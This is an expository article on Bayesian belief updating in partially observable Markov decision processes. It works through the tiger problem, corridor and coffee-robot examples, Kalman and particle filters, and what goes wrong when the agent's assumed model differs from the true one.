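# Bayesian belief updating in partially observable Markov decision processes, and what happens when the model is wrong

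## The problem of acting when the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that repeatedly chooses actions without fully observing the state of its world. Control theorists and operations researchers developed it from the 1960s on, and researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics adopted it later. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives examples including machine maintenance, bridge inspection, medical treatment planning, robot navigation and spoken dialogue systems. The agent usually keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. The update requires a model of how the world behaves. If that model is wrong, the agent can still compute the update, but the resulting beliefs will not match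 the world.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with the example of a robot that moves around a large office building. The robot has a map but does not know its location. When it tries to move to the next intersection, it sometimes stays put or goes too far. Its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, or a T-junction for an L-junction. Even with perfect sensors, the robot could not always determine its location, because many places in an office building look the same. It may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of some floor but have no idea whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh.

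The simplest controller for such a robot is a lookup table that maps its current observation to its next action. Suppose the charging dock lies to the left of one junction and to the right of another that looks identical. Any single action the table lists for "junction" will be wrong at one of them. Roboticists call this problem perceptual aliasing, where places look alike to the sensors but need different actions. Kaelbling and colleagues add that such fixed tables tend to trap a robot in loops, because it repeats the same move whenever it returns to the same view.

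### States, rewards and policies

The state s is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next. When the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s' with probability T(s'|s,a), called the transition distribution, and the agent receives a numerical reward with mean R(s,a). Under the Markov property, once the current state and action are known, the earlier past does not help predict the next state or reward.

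A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation the agent can face. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. A less arbitrary way to interpret γ is as the probability that the process continues after each step, since the expected undiscounted total then equals the expected discounted sum.

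If the agent sees the state at every step, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, so the agent gains nothing by remembering the past. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, borrows an older description of an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads, and describes a partially observable MDP (POMDP) as the same pond in fog.

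*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses a small example to show how badly an agent can do if it reacts only to its current observation. The agent has two actions and can be in either of two states, which look identical to it. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of r, while the other action leaves it where it is and gives a reward of −r. The action that earns r in one state earns −r in the other.

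| Policy | Discounted total | With r = 1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state, always moves | r/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Always the same action, lucky start | r − γr/(1−γ) | −8 |
| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates the two actions, unlucky start | −r + γr/(1−γ) | 8 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce an agent's reward by an arbitrarily large amount. The size of the loss is less informative than the change of sign, because raising r scales every row of the table. An agent that could earn 10 loses 8 if it always reacts the same way, but it recovers nearly all of the difference by remembering only its last action.

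They nevertheless proposed randomised policies without memory rather than beliefs, because methods for estimating the state require a lot of computation and make strong assumptions about the environment, such as knowing in advance how many states it has. In their own example such a policy scores 0 against a possible 8, but their objection to the assumptions is fair.

### The POMDP and its growing history

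A POMDP adds observations to an MDP. It is a tuple (S, A, Ω, T, O, R), where S, A and Ω are finite sets of states, actions and observations, T is the transition distribution, O is the observation distribution, and R is the mean reward. O(o|s',a) is the probability that the agent receives observation o after taking action a and reaching state s'. Running a POMDP also requires a discount factor γ and a prior b₀, the agent's belief before it has observed anything.

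Spaan illustrates this with a robot that moves around a circular corridor with 26 positions and three identical doors. The action "forward" moves the robot 3, 4 or 5 positions with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives T. Its sensor reads "door" with probability 0.9 in front of a door and "corridor" with probability 0.9 elsewhere, which gives O. The prior is uniform over all 26 positions.

One step goes like this. The world is in some state s, which the agent cannot see. The agent takes action a, the world moves to s', and the agent receives o. By convention the agent learns only from o and not from the reward. (In the two-state example the sign of the reward would have given the state away at once. A modeller who wants the agent to use such information has to write it into the observations.)

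The agent must therefore choose each action based on its history, a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂ and so on up to the latest observation. In their 2024 tutorial *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel define a policy as a sequence of functions, one for each time step, that take all the observations and actions so far as input. They note that the policy also depends implicitly on the prior.

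That definition covers all optimal behaviour, but nobody could store such a policy as a table. With |A| actions and |Ω| observations, there are (|A|·|Ω|)ᵗ possible histories after t steps. Three actions and two observations give about 60 million histories after ten steps, and a robot that runs for a day takes many more steps than that. We therefore want a summary of the history that stays the same size however long the agent runs and keeps all the information the agent could use.

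The most probable state is not enough to act on, because it doesn't show whether the agent is 99% sure of it or 30% sure. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a lost agent should perhaps ask for directions or look for a landmark, and to do that it must register that it is lost. The belief b(s) keeps the whole distribution over states. It takes one number per state, however many steps the agent has taken, and if the agent computes it by Bayes' rule from the correct T, O and prior, the full history adds no further information.

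### A complete and correct model

In this subject, "model" means T, O, R and the prior together. The word can refer to either the true model, the distributions that govern the world, or the assumed model, the distributions the agent computes with. This ambiguity does little harm in textbooks but a lot in practice. An engineer who writes O("door") = 0.9 into a robot's software has fixed the assumed model, but the true value depends on the sensor, the lighting and the colour of the doors.

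The classical theory assumes that the agent's model matches the true process. Monahan states that in a POMDP only the current state is uncertain, and every other element of the decision process is known. He puts problems in which the agent does not know, say, the transition probabilities into a separate literature. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the task as planning given "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and a reward structure. In their account, an agent plans with the reward it expects under its belief. They argue that this does not reward the agent for merely believing it is in a good state, because a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities of the states. This argument does not hold if the model is wrong.

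Kara and Yüksel describe the mildest way the two models can differ, in which an observer has the correct T and O and knows which policy is in use, but starts from the wrong prior. A filter is any procedure that updates a belief recursively, and this observer is running an incorrectly initialised filter instead of the true one. There is a good deal of mathematical theory on whether later observations bring the two filters together. Errors in T, O or R differ from a wrong prior because the agent applies them again at every step.

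The assumption of a known model dates from the subject's origins in control theory. Monahan credits Shiryaev and Dynkin with the first studies of controlling random processes under incomplete state information, and Drake with the first explicit POMDP. Karl Johan Åström treated the problem in a technical paper for IBM's Nordic Laboratory, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information* (1964), and then in the journal article that later authors usually cite, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965).

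Such problems were hard to solve on a computer because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only two states. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed that with finitely many decisions left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities, so a finite list of linear pieces describes it exactly. They outlined an algorithm for computing the list and illustrated it with a machine-maintenance problem. Two decades later, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced the framework to artificial intelligence researchers, along with a faster algorithm and a small example problem about a tiger.

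### The tiger problem

An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent can open either door, or it can wait and listen, which carries a small penalty and is not entirely reliable. Opening a door resets the problem, with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door. The numbers below come from Kaelbling and colleagues.

| Action | What happens to the tiger (T) | What the agent hears (O) | Reward (R) |
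|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | Stays where it is | Correct side with probability 0.85, wrong side with 0.15 | −1 |
| Open the door without the tiger | Moves to either side with probability 0.5 | Either side with probability 0.5, so no information | +10 |
| Open the door with the tiger | Moves to either side with probability 0.5 | Either side with probability 0.5, so no information | −100 |

The prior probability is 0.5 for each door. If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is behind a given door, opening that door has an expected reward of 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p. At p = 0.5, this is −45, compared with −1 for listening, so the agent should listen.

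Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. The probability p that the tiger is behind the right-hand door is now 0.15, and opening that door still loses 6.5 on average. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, Bayes' rule lowers p to about 0.03, and opening the door earns about 6.7 on average. If the second report comes from the right instead, it cancels the first and p returns to 0.5. The belief therefore depends only on the difference between the number of left and right reports. Starting from an even belief, the optimal rule is to listen until one side has two more reports than the other, then open the opposite door.

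Two listens in a row from an even belief agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so the agent listens about 2.7 times per round. It opens the tiger's door in about 3% of rounds. Its average reward, including the penalties for listening, is roughly 4 per round.

The rule applies to an agent with many actions left. With one action left, opening beats listening whenever p is below 0.1. With two actions left, it is optimal to listen at every belief, because opening a door resets the problem. An agent that opens a door now has no information about where the tiger is for its last move, and can do no better than listen. It does better to listen now and choose with more information at the end. According to *POMDP Example Domains*, an online collection of test problems, the 1994 version used a discount factor of 0.75 and a later variant uses 0.95. The stopping rule is the same under both, although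 the value of starting from an even belief is about 1.9 under the former and 19.4 under the latter.

The problem is a simplistic model of robotics. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey that uses it as a running example, acknowledges that it lacks meaningful dynamics, because no action moves the world from one state to another in any structured way. The problem is also easy to solve. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses it to test deep reinforcement learning, and most of the trained networks found the optimal policy. It is still a useful example because readers can check every number by hand.

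An agent that follows the rule does not have to compute probabilities while it runs. Cassandra and colleagues draw the policy as a graph with five nodes, which amounts to a counter that goes up when the agent hears the tiger on one side, goes down when it hears it on the other, and opens a door at plus or minus two. The threshold of two depends on the model. If the tiger is less dangerous, the optimal agent listens once or not at all. If listening is correct with probability 0.65 instead of 0.85, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should wait for a difference of five. A counter that stops at two is therefore built for an accuracy of 0.85, and because it stores only the difference between the counts, the agent has no record that would reveal that its hearing is worse.

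## How Bayes' rule updates a belief, and why the belief can replace the history

Suppose an agent holds a belief b(s), takes action a and receives observation o. Its new belief b'(s') is the probability that the world is now in state s', given all of that:

b'(s') = O(o|s',a) Σₛ T(s'|s,a) b(s) / Pr(o|a,b)

The sum runs over every state s the world could have been in before the action. Pr(o|a,b) is the probability the agent would have assigned to o just before receiving it. The formula does not include the mean reward R, which matters only when the agent chooses what to do.

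### Predict, weight, normalise

The agent first predicts where its action has taken the world, ignoring the observation. For each s' it adds up all the ways of getting there:

b̄(s') = Σₛ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

This step relies on two assumptions. The first is that, given s and a, the next state does not depend on anything earlier (the Markov property). The second is that the choice of a carries no information about s beyond what is already in b(s), which the agent computed before choosing a. This holds if the agent picks its actions using only its past observations and actions, plus perhaps a coin toss. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, draws the POMDP this way, with no arrow from the hidden state to the action. The second assumption fails if somebody better informed chooses the actions. For example, a car's computer might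 track whether the road is icy while a human drives. If the driver brakes because she can see ice, her braking is evidence of ice, and a computer that treats it as an ordinary action will ignore that evidence.

When the assumption does hold, the belief doesn't depend on why the agent chose its past actions. Kara and Yüksel point out that the probability of a state given only the observations depends on the policy in use, but the probability given both the observations and the past actions does not. An agent can therefore change its policy halfway through a task and keep its belief.

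Next the agent weights each predicted value by how well that state explains the observation, which gives O(o|s',a) b̄(s'). The assumption here is that, given s' and a, the observation does not depend on the previous state or on earlier observations. A camera with dirt on its lens violates it. The same wrong reading comes back ten times, and the update counts it as ten independent pieces of evidence. (The usual repair is to make the dirt part of the state.)

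The weighted values no longer add up to 1, so the agent divides each of them by their total:

Pr(o|a,b) = Σₛ' O(o|s',a) b̄(s')

An agent that observes its rewards can weight by their probabilities in the same way.

### Going east twice in a four-cell corridor

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four cells in a row, numbered from west to east. Cell 3 is the goal. The agent can tell whether it is in the goal cell, but the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays put. The agent starts with equal belief in the three other cells, moves east twice, and doesn't see the goal after either move.

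| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after going east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Belief after not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Prediction after going east again | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Belief after not seeing the goal again | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

In the first prediction, the agent reaches cell 3 if it was in cell 2 and the move worked (0.9 × 0.333) or if it was in cell 4 and the move went the wrong way (0.1 × 0.333), for a total probability of 0.333. It is in cell 1 only if the move failed from cell 1 or cell 2, which has probability 0.067. Not seeing the goal then rules out cell 3 and leaves the other predictions unchanged. These add up to 0.667, and dividing each by that sum gives the new belief.

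The second round works the same way. The prediction lowers the probability of cell 1 to 0.055, and dividing by the total, 0.55, brings it back to exactly 0.100. The agent is now fairly confident that it is in cell 4, but because any move can fail, it never rules out the other two cells.

Multiplying the two totals gives 0.367, the probability under the model of not seeing the goal either time when going east twice. A statistician would use this number to compare two models of the corridor. The update divides by each step's total and then discards it, so an agent with a poor model can keep producing beliefs that add up to 1 while its observations become less and less likely under that model.

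The corridor's sensor makes no errors, so weighting only rules out cells. An exercise in *Beliefs*, a chapter of the 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, uses a noisier sensor. An aircraft has a fault with probability 0.05, and an aircraft without one develops one with probability 0.05 during the next step. A warning comes on with probability 0.7 if there is a fault and 0.01 if there isn't. The plane keeps flying and the warning comes on. The predicted probability of a fault is 0.0975, the weighted values are 0.068 for a fault and 0.009 for no fault, and the new belief in a fault is 0.88. This result depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the actual rate is 10%, the correct belief is 0.43.

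### Observations the model rules out

If Pr(o|a,b) is zero, the formula divides zero by zero and the new belief is undefined. Such an observation has probability zero if the model is correct, but can occur quickly if the model is wrong.

Suppose an agent in the same corridor assumes that its moves always succeed. After going east once without seeing the goal, it believes it is in cell 2 or cell 4 with probability 0.5 each. After going east again without seeing the goal, it is certain that it is in cell 4. It then goes west, which according to its model must take it to the goal. But moves actually succeed only 90% of the time, and the chance of not seeing the goal after this move is 32%.

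An agent that assumes a success rate of 0.99 is also wrong, but its belief recovers. After going east twice, it assigns 97% probability to cell 4. When it then goes west and doesn't see the goal, its belief becomes (0.749, 0.003, 0, 0.248), close to the correct belief of (0.739, 0.031, 0, 0.229). The observation could correct most of the error because the agent had given failed moves a small probability instead of ruling them out.

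The code in *Beliefs* handles an impossible observation by resetting to a uniform belief over all states. This keeps the program running but discards everything the agent has learned, including the observation that triggered the reset. In the corridor, the reset would assign a 25% probability to the goal cell just after the agent had seen that it wasn't in that cell. The chapter advises modellers to avoid assigning zero probability to observations, and to use simpler models with more spread-out distributions when they do not know T and O well.

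Zeros in the prior are harmful too. If a state starts with zero probability and no transition leads into it, no observation can raise that probability. The filter stability theorems that Kara and Yüksel review therefore require the assumed prior to give some probability to everything that is possible under the true prior.

### Why the belief loses nothing

A sufficient statistic must let the agent do as well as it could with the full history. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) credits Åström's 1965 article with the proof that the belief is sufficient. The proof uses two inductions, one forwards in time and one backwards.

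Induction on the length of the history shows that the recursive update gives b(s) = Pr(s|h) for every history h that can occur. Before the agent acts, b is the prior, so the equality holds by definition. If it holds for a history h, and the agent then takes action a and receives observation o, the derivation above, with Pr(s|h) in place of b(s), gives the probability of each next state s' given the longer history. The equality therefore holds for the longer history too. Because the update uses h only through b, two histories that lead to the same belief will still share a belief after the same action and observation.

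The backward induction shows that the best achievable reward also depends on h only through b. Let Vₙ(h) be the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get in its last n steps, starting from history h. With n = 0 this is zero for every history. Suppose Vₙ depends only on the belief. With n + 1 steps left,

Vₙ₊₁(h) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s,a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o|a,b) Vₙ(b') ]

where b' is the updated belief after a and o. Everything on the right is a function of b, so Vₙ₊₁ is too, and so is the action that achieves the maximum. Two agents with different pasts but the same belief therefore have the same best action. With rewards discounted over an infinite future, the steps after the nth contribute an amount that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the result carries over.

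Other summaries can also replace the history. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) shows that a summary is sufficient if it determines the expected reward of each action and, together with the action, the probabilities of its own next value. The best policy based on such a summary performs as well as the best policy based on the full history. The counter from the tiger problem is an example. If the agent has heard the tiger on the left d more times than on the right, the probability that it is on the left is 0.85ᵈ / (0.85ᵈ + 0.15ᵈ), so d and the belief contain the same information. The last few observations usually don't meet these conditions, because older information may still matter.

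The proof also assumes that the state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next. Hauskrecht notes that beliefs over the state are not sufficient when actions or observations are delayed. If a command takes effect one step late, the next state depends on a command that s does not include, so the modeller has to add the pending command to the state.

A more serious limit is that the belief is sufficient only relative to a model. The tiger counter does not record how accurate the agent's hearing is, and the belief over cells likewise does not retain evidence about how often moves fail. This omission is harmless to the corridor agent only if its assumed failure rate is correct.

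### A decision problem whose states are beliefs

Because the belief is sufficient, we can treat it as the state of an ordinary, fully observed decision problem. This belief MDP keeps the original actions. Its reward is the average of R over the belief:

ρ(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s,a)

Given b, a and o, the update fixes the next belief, so the only randomness in the transition is which observation arrives, with probability Pr(o|a,b). From the starting belief in the corridor, going east leads to certainty about the goal with probability 1/3 and to (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450) with probability 2/3. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is the prediction (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300). The weighted average of the possible next beliefs always equals the prediction, so an agent can expect an observation to change its belief, but the expected change from the prediction is zero.

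An optimal policy for the belief MDP, combined with the correct update, is optimal for the original POMDP. If the assumed model is wrong, the belief MDP is still well defined and has an optimal policy, and solving it does not reveal the error. But its rewards and transition probabilities describe the assumed world, while the observations come from the true one.

### Why the value function is convex

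The value function gives the highest expected reward the agent can get from each belief. Smallwood and Sondik showed that this function is piecewise linear and convex when finitely many steps remain. Their result follows from comparing complete plans.

Consider a complete plan for the next t steps, which specifies a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a policy tree. If the world starts in state s, following plan p has some expected value αₚ(s). An agent that is unsure of the state gets Σₛ b(s) αₚ(s), which is linear in b. The agent will use whichever plan is best for its belief, so

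Vₜ(b) = maxₚ Σₛ b(s) αₚ(s)

With two states, each plan's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of the states. The value function is the maximum of these lines at each point, so it is piecewise linear and convex.

The tiger problem with one action left shows this. Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the left door is worth 10 − 110p, opening the right door is worth 110p − 100, and listening is worth −1. The value function falls until p = 0.1, stays at −1 until p = 0.9, and then rises.

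Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, gives the proof one step at a time, in a form that leads directly to an algorithm. (He minimises costs, so his function is concave.) The difficulty is that the updated belief b' is not linear in b, because of the division by Pr(o|a,b). But the expected future value multiplies each Vₙ(b') by that same Pr(o|a,b), and the two cancel. What remains for each observation is

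maxₚ Σₛ' αₚ(s') O(o|s',a) Σₛ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

which is again a maximum of linear functions of b. Adding such terms over observations and taking the maximum over actions keeps the shape. Hauskrecht cautions that the value function for an infinite future, which is the limit of these, need not have finitely many pieces. It is still convex, and *Convex Is Back* exploits this by building convexity into the training of neural networks that estimate values.

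The number of plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. The tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, has 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four. Most plans are not the best at any belief, so exact algorithms discard them to save work. In the worst case, they can't discard any. Krishnamurthy notes that solving a finite-horizon POMDP exactly is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

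### Why information has value

For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value of the average. The possible beliefs after an observation average out to the prediction, so

Σₒ Pr(o|a,b) V(b') ≥ V(b̄)

On average, an agent that chooses after seeing an observation does at least as well as one that chooses without it. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) states this for POMDPs as the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves more generally that if one source of evidence spreads the resulting beliefs out further than another, while keeping the same average, it is at least as valuable in every decision problem.

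The inequality allows the value to be zero. Suppose the tiger agent has an even belief and one action left. A free report would move p to 0.15 or 0.85. Both are on the flat part of the value function, so the agent will listen whichever report it gets, and the report is worth nothing. With two free reports, the agent has a 0.745 probability of getting reports that agree, in which case it can open a door for an expected reward of 6.7. Otherwise it returns to an even belief and an expected reward of −1. The average is 4.7, compared with −1 for no reports, so the two reports together are worth 5.7. Even if each report reduced the agent's reward by 1, getting both would be better than getting neither. A planner that judged each report on its own would reject the first at that charge, because a single report is worth nothing.

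Convexity guarantees that learning more will not lower the agent's value on average, across everything it might learn. A particular observation still can, as when the agent becomes sure it is in a terrible state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the value function as a bowl that may be tipped on its side.

The belief MDP gives the agent no reward for learning itself. The agent listens because doing so leads to higher rewards later. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, contrasts this with active inference, a framework from neuroscience that adds an explicit bonus for expected changes in belief. Wei shows that the bonus partly makes up for a planner that ignores the observations it will receive later. The bonus also makes the reward concave in the belief, so the agent may keep collecting information when it should be doing its task.

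The averages in all of these results use Pr(o|a,b), the agent's own forecast of what it will observe. Even with a wrong model, the value function is convex and the agent computes that information can't hurt. But if the tiger agent assumes its hearing has an accuracy of 0.85 when it is no better than chance, it will do worse than if it ignored what it hears, because it will open doors for an average reward of −45 each.

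### The cost of an exact update, and two special cases

Updating a belief takes much less computation than planning. The prediction takes one multiplication for every pair of old and new states, or |S|², which is 16 for the corridor and 676 for a robot with 26 possible positions. The other two steps take about |S| operations each. The amount of computation per step stays the same however long the agent runs. If each state leads to only a few others, the agent can skip the zeros in T. The prediction for the 26-position robot then takes only 78 multiplications if each move has three possible outcomes.

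But the number of states, |S|, can be enormous. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so a full update takes about a trillion multiplications. When the state includes continuous quantities such as position and speed, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution.

Without a choice of action, a POMDP is a hidden Markov model, the standard tool for problems such as speech recognition, and the belief update is the forward algorithm. Krishnamurthy defines a POMDP as a hidden Markov model with controls. All the theory of filtering for hidden Markov models therefore applies, with the complication that the agent's actions influence what it observes.

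The other classic case is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. If the next state and the observation are linear functions of the state plus Gaussian noise, and the prior is Gaussian, then every later belief is also Gaussian, so the agent only has to store a mean and a covariance. For example, suppose a robot on a straight track believes it is at 10 m, with a variance of 4. It tries to move forward 1 m, and the motion adds a variance of 1, so the prediction is 11 m with a variance of 5. Its position sensor also has a variance of 5 and reads 13 m. The filter moves the estimate 5/(5 + 5), or half, of the way from the prediction to the reading, which gives 12 m, and the variance falls to 2.5.

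The new variance does not depend on the reading, because a Kalman filter computes it entirely from the assumed noise levels. If the sensor had read 111 m, the estimate would have jumped to 61 m, but the variance would still have been 2.5. A surprising reading therefore moves the estimate without adding any uncertainty. *Beliefs* gives the example of an autonomous car waiting at a traffic light. The filter keeps running and the belief shrinks towards a single point, so when the car moves off, new readings may conflict with an overconfident position estimate. The chapter suggests setting a minimum variance. A single Gaussian also cannot represent the belief that a robot is on either the fourth floor or the seventh. The extended Kalman filter, which approximates nonlinear dynamics as linear, has the same limitation.

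### Particle filters

A particle filter represents the belief by m sampled states, called particles, so that a state with probability 0.3 accounts for about 30% of them. To update, the filter moves each particle to a new state s' drawn at random from T(·|s,a) and gives it the weight O(o|s',a). It then draws m particles from these, with probability proportional to weight. These are the same three steps as in the exact update, with random draws in place of the sum. The amount of computation depends on m rather than |S|², and particles can cluster around several places at once.

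LaValle (2020), in *Particle filtering*, notes that the approximation converges to the true belief as the number of samples grows, and that the main difficulty is getting enough samples in the places that matter. "True" here means the belief that exact updating would produce with the same T and O. Adding particles reduces sampling error but not errors in the model, so if T is wrong, a large number of particles will closely approximate the wrong belief.

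With too few particles, a filter can fail even when the model is right. *Beliefs* describes a caver who has lost his lantern in a maze and can only feel which sides of him have walls. He stops to rest but keeps his filter running. He learns nothing while resting, so his belief should not change. But each round of resampling randomly drops a few locations, and a location that has lost all its particles never gets them back. Eventually all the particles are in one place, which may not be where he is. When he gets up and walks one step east, the walls he feels match none of the particles, so every weight is zero and he has again made an observation that the filter treats as impossible.

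One remedy is to inject some random particles at every step, but this makes the belief less accurate when nothing has gone wrong. A more selective version in the same chapter tracks a fast and a slow running average of the mean weight, and injects particles only when the fast one drops well below the slow one, for example to less than half of it. In the caver's case, with 16 particles, it injects the first five random ones after the third observation that matches nothing. The mean weight is an estimate of Pr(o|a,b), which the exact update discards, so this filter can detect when observations become less likely than before. It responds by spreading out the belief, without changing T or O. If the model has been equally wrong from the start, both averages are low and the filter injects nothing.

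## What the transition, observation and reward distributions each supply

The prior, T, O and R do different jobs. In *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes*, a robot fetches coffee for its user. It receives a reward if the user wants coffee and has it, receives a penalty if the user wants coffee and doesn't have it, and can make a quick inspection to check whether the user wants any. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only hidden fact is whether the user wants coffee. Suppose also that an inspection gives the right answer with probability 0.8, the user changes her mind with probability 0.1 at each step, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that she wants coffee.

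### Old evidence, new evidence and what they are for

An inspection is four times as likely to return "yes" when the user wants coffee (0.8) as when she doesn't (0.2). A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that she wants coffee by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, which raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.8. If the predicted probability had been 0.2, the same answer would have raised it only to 0.5. O contributes only this ratio between states to the update. A "yes" would change the belief by the same amount if the inspection returned it only 8% of the time when she wants coffee and 2% of the time when she doesn't, and otherwise returned nothing. An observation that is equally likely in every state leaves the belief unchanged, however rare it is.

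The robot now goes to the kitchen and observes nothing for a while. During this time, the transition distribution T determines how much the earlier evidence still affects the robot's belief. The table gives its belief that the user wants coffee.

| Chance of a change of mind, per step | After the inspection | 1 step later | 5 steps later | 20 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
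| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the chance of a change is ε, each step multiplies the belief's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2ε. A user who changes her mind with probability 0.9 is therefore as easy to track as one who does so with probability 0.1. In the first case the belief swings to 0.26 and then back to 0.69, but it loses information at the same rate as in the second. Evidence disappears when different states lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, which frequent change alone does not cause. Opening a door in the tiger problem has the effect shown in the bottom row.

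The prior fades at the same rate as any other old evidence, because each belief serves as the prior for the next step. In the top row, the prior stays in the odds as a fixed factor that only new observations can outweigh.

R doesn't affect the belief that follows from a given history, but it does affect how the robot acts on that belief, and therefore which histories it is likely to have. Suppose that delivering coffee is worth 1 if the user wants it and −c if she doesn't, and that waiting is worth 0. Delivering then has a positive expected reward if the robot's belief that she wants coffee is above c/(1 + c), which is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.9 for c = 9. Two robots with the same belief of 0.8 can therefore act differently, with the c = 1 robot delivering the coffee and the c = 9 robot inspecting again.

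The agent also uses T and O to plan. T predicts where its actions will lead, and O predicts what it will observe along the way. An error in either can therefore harm both its beliefs and its plans. An error in R harms only its plans, unless the agent treats its rewards as evidence.

### The list of states

This arithmetic assumes that "wants coffee" and "doesn't want coffee" is the right list of states. Fox's *Bayesian Filtering*, a set of robotics lecture slides, lists the assumptions behind the update as a static world, independent noise and a perfect model. "Static world" here means that the robot's own position is the only hidden thing that affects more than one sensor reading. A person who walks alongside the robot and blocks its sensor for a minute violates this assumption. The coffee problem also assumes stationary dynamics, meaning that an action has the same effects whenever the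 robot takes it.

Whether the Markov property holds, the distributions stay fixed, and observation errors are independent depends mostly on the choice of states. Each assumption can fail for one list of states and hold for a longer one. For example, if a robot's moves fail more often as its battery runs down, T drifts unless the state includes the battery's charge. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about observations that depend on the previous state as well as the new one. A modeller can always convert such a problem into an ordinary POMDP by enlarging the state space.

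Suppose the coffee robot inspects by looking at the user's mug, which is empty with probability 0.8 if she wants coffee and 0.2 if she doesn't, and that nobody touches the mug between looks. With two states, the update counts a second look at the empty mug as new evidence and raises the belief that she wants coffee from 0.8 to about 0.94 (ignoring changes of mind). The repair is to include the mug in the state. After the first look, the only states left are "wants coffee, mug empty" at 0.8 and "doesn't want coffee, mug empty" at 0.2. In both, the second look is certain to find an empty mug, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 0.8, as it should.

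Each yes-or-no fact that the modeller adds doubles the number of states and needs its own entries in T and O. *Motion models*, from a Cornell robotics course, says that an incomplete list is often preferable because it saves computation, and that these filters have proved surprisingly robust in practice. The claim of robustness is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, and it concerns robots that receive many readings per second. Adding a missing fact also requires the modeller to think of it. If the dynamics drift for reasons nobody has identified, the modeller has nothing to add, and the agent has to learn from its data instead.

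### When a reward is also an observation

The standard belief update does not use the reward. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025), for example, leaves it out. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the reward a probability distribution, but its history still includes only actions and observations.

There are decent reasons to leave out the reward. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, describe rewards as a way to rank behaviours by how well they solve the task, rather than a part of the environment like states and observations. A designer can often compute rewards during training, in a simulator that has access to the hidden state, but not once the agent is in use. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*, define the reward as a function of the observation,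 so an agent that has seen the observation learns nothing more from the reward.

Leaving rewards out of the belief update is a mistake if the agent sees them and they depend on something hidden that the observation doesn't reveal. For example, if the coffee robot is penalized while standing idle without coffee, the user must have wanted some.

To derive the correct update, let P(r|s,a,s') be the probability of reward r when action a takes the world from s to s'. Assume that, given s, a and s', the reward and the observation are independent. The joint probability of being in s, moving to s' and receiving both r and o is then b(s) T(s'|s,a) P(r|s,a,s') O(o|s',a). Summing over s and dividing by the total gives

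b'(s') = O(o|s',a) Σₛ P(r|s,a,s') T(s'|s,a) b(s) / Pr(o,r|a,b)

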